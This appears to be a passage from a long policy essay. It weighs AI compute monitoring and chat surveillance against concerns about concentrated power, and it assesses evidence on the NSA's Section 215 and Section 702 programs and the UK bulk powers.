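A threshold of 10^25 FLOPs still applies to well-funded organisations, but a threshold of 10^22 would include university departments and some individuals, and could not accurately be called "large-scale". Compliance costs matter even at higher thresholds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 cutoff could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. As IT之家 describes it, Anthropic's advice concerns large developers' models. A law that kept that restriction would answer part of Sacks's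 objection.

The list of questions that monitoring is meant to answer is also growing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants auditors to verify what AI companies use their compute for, such as research on new abilities, safety research or serving customers. He argues that a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody checks, so auditors would have to account for all of the company's compute. To enforce a delay on a company's internal use of new models, auditors would also have to verify that models serving customers were not secretly doing the company's own research.

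In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all its workloads and publish only a summary. This would bring monitoring close to ordinary users. The sample database has a column for the user, and the entries for outside customers contain what look like an access key and a login identifier. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but that more auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

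Supporters can reply that these audits target companies and that auditors need totals rather than users' names. Structured transparency might let auditors confirm the totals without seeing user identities, and a statute could forbid the company from sharing those identities with anyone else, but that protection would end if legislators repealed the law. A database without user identifiers would be safer, but auditors would find it harder to check whether a supposed customer was really the company's own research team.

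## The case against building monitoring systems

A later legislature can repeal safeguards like these, and opponents of AI monitoring see that as a reason not to build the systems at all. Some worry about who will end up controlling them. Others think governments should put the effort into defences instead, and still others argue that AI has removed the practical limits that once made stored data tolerable. These arguments do not depend on one another.

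### Howard on concentrated power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most advanced models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model. He concludes that a government wanting to rule out misuse must keep the model itself away from the public and let people use only a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

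The people who still have the full model can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster. If AI becomes the most powerful technology, they gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Ambitious people will then steal the model, bribe someone for it, or seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control it. Howard thinks a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He also doubts that society could reverse the arrangement, because the surveillance needed to enforce it might defeat even a violent revolt.

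Howard expects this surveillance to spread to everyone. Developers who wanted to avoid monitoring would buy from any chip maker that left it out, so the rule would have to bind every manufacturer. Volunteers could also train a model together on gaming computers. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, who had proposed a way to monitor AI chips, as conceding that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing citizens' use of their personal computers, which Shavit considered highly unacceptable. Howard replies that control would not work without such policing.

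Some arithmetic supports him. A home graphics card that sustained 30 trillion useful operations per second, day and night, would perform about 10^21 FLOP in a year. At that rate, 10,000 volunteers could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year if their slow internet connections didn't slow the work. But recruiting 10,000 strangers in secret is hard, and a government could learn about the project without putting a device in anyone's laptop.

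A more serious problem for Howard is that power over AI is concentrating without any licensing board. The companies that own most of the world's AI compute acquired it without a monitoring law. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that developers make models more intelligent by using ever more computing power, data and electricity, so AI is moving into larger data centres rather than onto smaller machines. Its author worries that concentrated power could be the "default path".

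Howard's argument is also much stronger against licences than against records. A licence determines who may build a model, while a register of large data centres gives the public information about companies that are already powerful. He supports some disclosure himself, including a duty to report when an automated AI system is connected to sensitive infrastructure. One of his reasons for waiting is also weaker now. He wrote that "we have time" and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

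### A system that changes hands

Sanchez objects to compulsory home cameras because a worse government could take over a system that had been used lawfully for years, and the same objection applies to AI monitoring. A government that had to build a system to monitor its critics would need money, staff, equipment and probably new legislation, and getting each of these would give the opposition time to organise. A government that inherited a working system would only have to change the rules or ignore them. Officials have misused surveillance databases even under governments that intended them to be used lawfully.

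In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher advises designers to assume that "one day we'll elect a would-be tyrant" and to build institutions that would survive it. He wants the government and military to modernise while oversight improves, rather than have the state do without powerful AI.

The best reply is that systems differ greatly in what they would give a tyrant. A register of data centres mostly contains the locations and capacities of large buildings, many of which a research group has already found from satellite images. With an archive of chats, he could identify people who had asked how to organise a strike or leave the country. The inheritance argument is therefore close to decisive against a government archive of everyone's prompts, but fairly weak against a chip register that holds no personal data. Its strength against customer records falls in between and depends on how many customers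 the records cover.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a case that would hold even if every future government were trustworthy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that society should prepare to withstand its misuse. They call this resilience, and contrast it with nonproliferation, or limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI.

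They argue that nonproliferation gets harder every year. The knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so monitoring data centres becomes less practical. To keep restrictions effective, governments would need "increasingly draconian measures". Restriction also creates a single point of failure, because a society that relies on keeping a model secret has no other defence ready if the model leaks.

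Resilience means putting defences where an attack would have to happen. A terrorist who gets advice from a chatbot still needs biological materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), therefore proposes better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to get around these controls. Such measures would help whether the attacker had used AI, a search engine or a textbook.

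Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers and defenders both use these tools, but defenders have better access to the systems they are protecting. Companies also pay outsiders who report flaws, and have improved browsers, operating systems and the way they distribute repairs. Governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites, and that AI could upset the balance again. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

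Narayanan and Kapoor also make a moral argument that does not depend on who wins this contest. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, and they think none has a sound basis. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This directly challenges the calculation used to justify extensive monitoring, which depends on a probability that nobody can measure. But uncertainty doesn't show that the risk is small, and people who bear the consequences of inaction could also object that nobody justified the inaction to them.

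In their 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would accept a ban on open-weight models, government approval of every release, or limits on researchers' movements between countries. They expect supporters who can't say to demand more restrictions as AI improves. The MIRI draft does set numerical limits, though it lets officials tighten some of them in an emergency.

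*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. A better objection is that attackers can adopt AI faster than defenders can. The essay expected AI's economic effects to take decades because organisations adopt technology slowly, but the follow-up acknowledges that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. Hospitals have to wait for budgets and staff before they can improve their defences. Resilience also needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor say the US federal government isn't known for doing well. They estimate that restriction delays the wide availability of similar abilities by a few months at most, but even that could matter a great deal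 to a hospital that is replacing its software.

Resilience involves some monitoring too. A company that screens DNA orders has to know who its customers are, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. They mostly object to monitoring meant to keep AI scarce. They and Bostrom both support tracking dangerous biological materials, which affects far fewer people than logging chats would.

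### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, combines resilience with Howard's distrust of central power. He calls his programme "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, and prefers those that don't put anyone in charge.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042, in a society that monitors the air closely and has little need to monitor people. Monitoring of wastewater and public social media has stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time people carry air testers that detect the new virus, and buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which together with the filters is enough to make the disease die out. Thousands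 of devices share their readings, using cryptography to minimise the risk of anyone misusing the data.

He explicitly rejects Bostrom's freedom tag because the danger often comes from central authorities. One of his examples is the possibility that research funded by major governments caused the Covid pandemic. He also considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military.

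The objection Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence may arrive before the defences do. He first proposes legal liability, preferably for users of AI systems, because making developers liable for every misuse would encourage them to check identities and monitor customers. He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

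If that weren't enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not switch off one company's chips and leave another's running. Consumer computers would be exempt.

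This is an unusually good answer to the inheritance problem, since a tyrant who captured the system could not use it to single out a critic. He could still do enormous damage, because all three signatures are required and any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. Hospitals and banks that had come to depend on AI would suffer with everyone else.

Buterin calls both measures temporary because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Five years looks too short for training. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a training run that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 4 × 10^22 in five years. The home graphics card in the earlier example would take about forty years to finish it. Faster chips would shorten that, and running a finished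 model takes far less compute than training one, so his conclusion that the measures are temporary still holds.

Buterin's later work focuses more on dispersing power. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that his essay "Balance of Power" proposes mandatory diffusion of technology to stop governments and corporations from pulling too far ahead. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which would provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom. Mandatory diffusion would make it harder for one group to dominate, but if the technology were as dangerous as Bostrom's easy nukes, diffusion would also give more people the means to cause a catastrophe.

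### Analysis without analysts

Governments have long been able to collect more than they could read. An analyst who takes one minute to read a chat and works 2,000 hours a year can read 120,000 chats, so reading a billion in a year would take more than 8,000 analysts. At 1,000 tokens per chat and an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, an AI model could read the same billion for $100,000. Even at a hundred times that price, many police forces could afford it.

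*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, argues that AI has automated work that used to need human analysts, such as interpreting what people write and answering complicated questions about their movements. The FBI's use of informants and paper index cards to pursue alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s looks archaic by comparison.

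The shortage of analysts worked like a legal protection, because an agency with a warehouse of recordings had to choose whom to investigate and had no time for most people. A law written in those conditions may permit an agency to hold data on the assumption that officials will examine very little of it. Once reading the data takes little labor, the same law permits much more surveillance without any change in its wording.

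*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) identifies four features of AI that increase a state's power: it can take in data on a whole population, draw conclusions that outsiders can't inspect, make predictions automatically and act in real time. The paper's examples from democracies include SyRI, a Dutch system that secretly scored people for their risk of welfare fraud. Most cases get only a line or two, so the paper is better evidence that such systems exist than of how often they cause harm.

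Real-time action may matter most, because it removes another human limit on enforcement. A police force whose AI flags a million suspects still has to send officers to talk to them, unless the penalty is automatic too. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* describes a Chinese man, Lao Duan, who lost his job and could not repay his loans. Cameras in Beijing recognised him at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

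Supporters of intelligence collection reply that faster analysis also finds more real threats. The Spokesman-Review reports both the view that such data can yield valuable intelligence on terrorists and foreign adversaries and the view that it can expose Americans' personal information without a warrant. Structured transparency could let machines read the chats without any official seeing them, but someone would still have to choose what question the analysis should answer. The argument about cheap analysis is also weak against compute monitoring, because a shortage of analysts never prevented anyone from counting data centres.

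### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In February 2026 this argument became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on access for all lawful purposes.

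In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive was not reassured by the word "lawful" because the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for very large numbers of people. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but thought domestic law had not caught up. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, similarly said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical.

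The government responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said it had never applied to an American company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's deal did not explicitly prohibit analyzing purchased data either.

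Anthropic challenged the Defense Department in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed the decision for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, but noted that it left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation made under the other law. The majority found sufficient grounds to conclude that continued use of Claude in the department's systems posed a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

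The dispute was about what the contract would permit, and it doesn't establish that the department had planned to surveil Americans on a large scale. It does show how little a company's refusal protects people. The government could punish the company and buy from a competitor the same day, and the data were for sale anyway. A law against buying such records without a warrant would bind the government whichever model it used. Leaving AI companies unmonitored would not prevent those purchases.

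### The evidence on chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful behaviour because they fear being watched or punished. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* argues that this can stop societies from changing their views. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely considered immoral, and acceptance grew partly because some people broke the rules and others saw that little harm followed. Fewer people would have broken those rules if everyone had expected to be caught.

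That claim covers decades and is hard to test. Researchers have measured smaller changes in what people look up. The best-known studies focus on June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance of the internet. The documents came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency.

In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney examined 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media, such as Al-Qaeda, dirty bombs and jihad. Monthly views of these articles had risen to about 3.0 million just before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Within two months they fell 27 percent, to about 2.2 million. They later dipped below 2.0 million, and 14 months after the revelations they were still under 2.5 million.

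Penney used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether the level or the slope changed afterwards. He found that both changed, and that less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern. The timing fits a chilling effect, and the decline lasted at least until his data ended in August 2014.

The design can't show why any particular reader stayed away. Some may have read about the same subjects elsewhere or used software that hid their identity. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The later dip below 2.0 million views is better evidence than the first drop, because views had been as low as 2.2 million earlier in the period.

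In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for more than 200 terms in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners. They had people rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the US government or embarrass them in front of others. After June 2013, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by a few percent relative to the rest. In other countries, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell too. Marthews and Tucker later described the effect as lasting longer abroad than in the United States.

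Comparing sensitive terms with ordinary ones in the same country helps rule out a general decline in searching, which would affect both. But Google publishes a relative index instead of the number of searches, and news events could still have affected the sensitive terms differently. Neither study can identify individuals. Together they make it likely that publicity about surveillance changed behaviour, but the size of the effect is uncertain, somewhere between a few percent and perhaps a quarter for the most alarming topics.

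The implications for chatbots are less clear. Both studies measured the response to a sudden revelation, whereas many people already know that AI companies keep their prompts. They may have stopped worrying, or they may already be holding back, in which case a new monitoring law would produce no visible drop. Outside researchers also lack public counts of prompts by topic comparable to Wikipedia's page views. A convincing test would be to tell randomly chosen users that officials might read their prompts, then compare their questions with other users'.

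Chatbot users often reveal more than Wikipedia readers because they explain why they are asking. State logging would probably affect their questions about abortion, debt or immigration status. A register of large computing sites gives them no such reason to hesitate, so this evidence counts against monitoring content but has almost no bearing on monitoring chips.

### What refusal leaves in place

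If a democracy refuses to build public monitoring, companies still keep and search their users' prompts. Voters can't remove a company's management, and customers may never learn what the company searches for. A state can also get a great deal of surveillance from systems it didn't build. Barez and colleagues note that Amazon's Ring doorbell business had more than 1,300 partnerships with US police forces before it paused its request portal in 2024.

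Howard and Buterin's partial answer is open-weight models, which people can use without leaving a chat log with any company. But most people will probably keep using the convenient hosted services, and the useful protections for them are limits on how long companies keep data and when the state can ask for it. Enforcing those limits requires a regulator with the power to inspect AI companies. This is also a form of monitoring, but the regulator monitors the companies on behalf of their users.

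Refusing to build monitoring systems might also do harm after a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures, and they recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. Supporters of limited monitoring, such as Bostrom, would therefore set it up before a disaster. Opponents reply that a frightened government would then inherit the system.

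History offers some support to both. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, before courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. Panic doesn't always give governments permanent new powers, though in both cases the government was trying to restrict information and had no surveillance system already running.

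Which side is right probably depends on what data the government collects under the early rules. After an AI-assisted attack, a government with good records of large computing sites could question the main developers immediately, and might feel less pressure to search everybody's chats. It would have to demand new data from many more companies to turn those records into surveillance of individuals, whereas a government with an archive of prompts would only have to run a new search.

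## Whether bulk surveillance programs improved security

An archive helps investigators only if they learn something from it that they would not have learned otherwise. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept an archive of Americans' phone records for years. Reviewers with access to the secret files later examined its claimed successes one by one and found almost no cases in which it had mattered. Reviewers with similar access judged some other programs much more favourably, including one that collects the emails of targeted foreigners and several British programs that collect data in bulk.

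### How the Section 215 program worked

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the FBI to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order the production of business records relevant to an investigation. The NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk since late 2001 on the president's authority alone, and in May 2006 the court accepted that Section 215 permitted it. Certain phone companies then had to send the agency nearly all their call records every day. Each record showed the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call, but not what was said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

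Medine told Congress (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014) that analysts could search the phone records only by starting from a "seed" number, and that one of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with those in the second hop (the third hop). If each phone had contact with 100 others and none overlapped, a single seed would lead to about a million phones.

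In principle, this gave the government three advantages over an ordinary demand to a phone company. The government already held the records, so a search took moments instead of days. The records went back five years, while companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. And the second hop could connect two suspects through someone nobody had reason to investigate. The reviewers accepted these advantages and asked whether they had ever changed anything.

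### The 54 plots

After Edward Snowden's disclosures made the program public in June 2013, officials defended it. President Obama said the NSA's surveillance had averted at least 50 threats. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House intelligence committee, said it had "stopped and thwarted" terrorist attacks 54 times, according to *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014).

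The agencies themselves made a weaker claim, listing 54 counterterrorism events in which Section 215 or a different program, Section 702, had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 of the 54 involved Section 215.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch that Medine then chaired, examined those 12 cases with full access to classified material. Its January 2014 report, which the civil-liberties group EFF (2014) filed in a lawsuit over the program, sorted the cases by the kind of help the phone records had given, with some cases counted under more than one kind.

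| Kind of help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Quick leads when an attack might be imminent | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. When the records did add details, the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information by other means.

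The best-known case was a plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email of an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him asking for the right mixture of ingredients for explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, followed him from Colorado to New York and searched apartments where his associates had bomb components. Zazi gave up the plan after learning that the police were watching him. The phone archive's only concrete contribution was a previously unknown number for Adis Medunjanin, a plotter the FBI already knew about. Officers arrested Medunjanin four months later, so the speed of the archive search made no apparent difference.

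The program arguably identified only one suspect, a San Diego cab driver named Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect connection between his phone and a Somali number it was tracking because the number was linked to the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation of Moalin and learned that he and three others were sending money to the group. Bergen and colleagues put the total at about $8,500. All four were convicted in 2013, but none had planned an attack. Bergen and colleagues also note that the FBI waited two months after the tip before wiretapping Moalin, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the archive's main benefit was speed.

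Even in this case, the board doubted that bulk collection had been necessary, because the NSA already had the Somali number and Moalin's phone had already come up in other FBI investigations. A federal appeals court read the classified record and concluded in 2020 that it did not support the impression officials had given of how important the program was to the case.

### The argument from 9/11

Supporters of the program also cited the September 11 attacks, which happened before it existed. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, but did not know that he was calling from San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later became one of the hijackers. Supporters argued that with an archive of domestic call records, analysts would have found his number and might have stopped the attacks.

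The board answered that the main problem was agencies not sharing what they had, since the CIA already knew that al-Mihdhar had a visa for the United States and failed to tell the FBI. The board also pointed out that the NSA knew the number of the safe house, so the government could have asked American phone companies which of their customers had called it. Such a request is much narrower than collecting everyone's records, but it depends on somebody finding the calls suspicious enough to make it, and the agencies' record before the attacks gives little assurance that anybody would have.

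### The two dissents

Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed closing the program. Brand thought the board had applied the wrong test. She argued that the archive was a precaution against the next large attack, and that its value might not become clear until one was under way and analysts had only hours to trace the attackers' contacts. She considered the actual intrusion small because the records contained no names and officials never looked at the vast majority of them. She was unwilling to end the program without an adequate alternative.

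Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the program, in its existing form, justified the risk to privacy, but she wanted to modify it. She thought her colleagues gave the program too little credit for corroborating information, helping investigators decide which leads to pursue, and providing "peace of mind" when a foreign plot had no American branch. She also challenged the majority by asking how much additional privacy people lost because of the archive if the FBI could get the same information with its other powers.

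The answer to Cook is that the other powers require an investigator to name a phone number and have a reason for wanting its records, so they affect far fewer people. Brand's argument is harder to dismiss, because no list of past cases can show how useful an archive would be in an emergency that has not happened. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any archive forever. Medine adopted the standard of the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks, under which the government must show that a power "materially enhances security" in order to keep it.

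### New America's count of terrorism cases

Bergen and colleagues, at the think tank New America, started with terrorism cases rather than the NSA's successes. They collected public information on 225 people with links to Al Qaeda or inspired by it, all of them either in the United States or Americans abroad. Prosecutors had charged them with terrorism offences since 2001, or they had died before they could face charges. The team then looked for what had started each investigation.

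| What started the investigation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity | 19 | 8.4% |
| Other intelligence, such as the CIA's or FBI's | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| Suspect publicised his own extremism | 9 | 4.0% |
| NSA, Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
| NSA, Section 215 | 4 | 1.8% |
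| NSA, unknown authority | 3 | 1.3% |
| Nobody prevented the attack | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

The four people in the Section 215 row are Moalin and his associates. The largest weakness in the data is the last row, which covers 62 investigations. If NSA surveillance had secretly started all of them, its share would rise from 7.5 percent to 35 percent. That is very unlikely, partly because an informant took part in 23 of them and partly because the government had strong reasons in 2013 to publicise its successes.

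Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal site Lawfare, called the study "fatally flawed" in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report* (2014). He objected that the NSA is a foreign intelligence agency, so a list of Americans is the wrong place to look for its work. He also argued that its best operations might disrupt something overseas without producing a criminal case. He added that information can matter long after an investigation begins, and that 24 of the 105 separate incidents on the list happened before 2006, when the court approved the Section 215 program.

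These are good objections to using the count against Section 702, which by law targets foreigners abroad. They are weaker when the count is used against Section 215, whose purpose was to find terrorists' contacts inside the United States. Without the 24 early incidents, Moalin's case is one of 81, or 1.2 percent. The board had also looked for ways the program helped at every stage of an investigation, as Wittes wanted, and still found few.

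### The successor program, 2015 to 2019

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215 but gave the NSA a narrower way to get phone records. Phone companies kept the data. The court had to approve each seed, the number a search started from, and the companies searched for its contacts (the first hop) and their contacts (the second). The NSA's computers automatically sent each new first-hop number back to the companies, so records kept arriving for as long as the order lasted.

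The government collected a very large number of phone records even when it started from specific suspects. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020), 14 court orders in 2018 produced 434 million records, some of them duplicates, involving 19 million phone numbers, or about 1.4 million numbers per order. Most of the people using these numbers had no direct contact with a suspect.

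The program produced 15 intelligence reports in four years, including two about the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando and one about a machete attack in Ohio. The FBI later found that 11 repeated information already in its files and two repeated information it had obtained through other legal powers. The remaining two contained new information. One led agents to vet a person, but they took no further action. The other concerned a phone number the authorities already knew, and led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

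Savage (2020), in *N.S.A. Phone Program Cost $100 Million, but Produced Only Two Unique Leads*, reported the price in the New York Times. Dividing it by the results gives the following:

| Result | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports | 15 | $6.7 million |
| Reports with information new to the FBI | 2 | $50 million |
| Significant investigations | 1 | $100 million |

The NSA called 15 reports an extremely low number. It told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands from a program of similar length and cost. Even 1,000 reports would have brought the cost down to $100,000 each.

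This was partly because people had changed how they communicated. The NSA told the board that phone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole social network because they left out communication through other channels. The phone companies had also supplied inaccurate records, which made analysts reluctant to rely on them. The agency suspended the program in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its problems with data and compliance.

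### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and fought over renewing in 2026, works differently. The NSA chooses a foreigner who is likely to have foreign intelligence information and whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. It then gives American companies an identifier, such as an email address, and they must hand over the associated communications, including their content. The court approves the general rules and categories each year, but not the individual targets. When an American writes to a target, the NSA gets those messages too.

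In July 2014, the same five board members who had divided over phone records agreed in a report that this program was valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from the program. In about 30 of the counterterrorism cases the board examined, it found that Section 702 had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 that it had supported an existing investigation. The cases led to well over a hundred arrests. Around 40 of the cases involved only people and plots abroad, and around 15 had some connection to the United States.

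Geoffrey Stone, a law professor who served on a separate White House review panel, called the difference between the two programs "night and day", according to Bergen and colleagues. Later, while the successor phone program was producing its 15 reports, Section 702 contributed to 12,474 NSA reports that concerned an American, and to others that did not. The number of reports is a crude measure, and the NSA expects more reports from a program that collects content, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to the method of counting.

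The board reviewed Section 702 again in 2023, with different members. They split three to two over how to protect Americans' privacy, but again concluded that the program made the country safer. The FBI had searched the data for information about Americans nearly five million times between 2019 and 2022, however, and the majority said the government had offered little justification of those searches' value. The program's usefulness for watching foreign targets therefore doesn't show that every later search of its data is useful.

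### Anderson's review of the British powers

Britain's government was asking Parliament in 2016 to put four bulk powers into a new surveillance law. After pressure from the opposition and from campaigners such as Liberty (2016), it asked David Anderson, a barrister who was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, to examine the case for them. The powers were:

- Bulk interception, which collects communications as they travel, mainly to or from places abroad.
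- Bulk acquisition, which takes phone and internet metadata from companies.
- Bulk personal datasets, such as travel or passport records about large numbers of people.
- Bulk equipment interference, or hacking many devices at once.

Just Security's *The UK Snooper's Charter and the Anderson Report on Bulk Powers* explains that much of the data obtained under each of the four bulk powers is not associated with any current target.

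*Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) found a proven operational case for three bulk powers and a distinct but not yet proven one for a fourth, bulk equipment interference. Anderson's security-cleared team had two months to examine about 60 detailed case studies from Britain's three intelligence agencies, along with internal documents. It also questioned some 85 officials, including on whether other methods could have achieved the same results.

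Several of the uses had little to do with terrorism. Professional Security describes how GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, used bulk interception to find malware that an overseas criminal gang had placed on a nationally important computer network, and police made arrests. In another case, GCHQ helped explain a destructive attack on a European media company by linking it to other attacks.

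In his note accompanying the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson emphasises that he looked only at the operational case for the powers, including alternatives. He did not decide whether they justified the loss of privacy, so a reader could accept all his findings and still oppose the powers.

### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the explanation is that Section 702 surveillance begins with a chosen target, while the Section 215 program collected data on everyone. That can't be the whole explanation, because the British powers also cover people whom nobody suspects.

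Investigators also learn more from content than from metadata. Zazi asked in his emails how to mix explosives. A record showing only that he had contacted a number in Pakistan would have been much less alarming, and thousands of innocent people would have had similar records. But this explanation has an exception too, since Anderson approved bulk acquisition, which collects metadata and is the closest British equivalent to Section 215.

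The most important difference is probably what investigators could have done instead. Inside the United States, the FBI can subpoena a suspect's records from a phone company, so an archive of the same records adds only speed, older records and further links in the chain of contacts. A British or American agency cannot compel a company in Yemen to do the same, so it may get nothing unless it intercepts the target's communications. Interception may also be the only option against some cyberattacks, where the defender does not know whose account to ask for and has to search traffic for signs of the malware.

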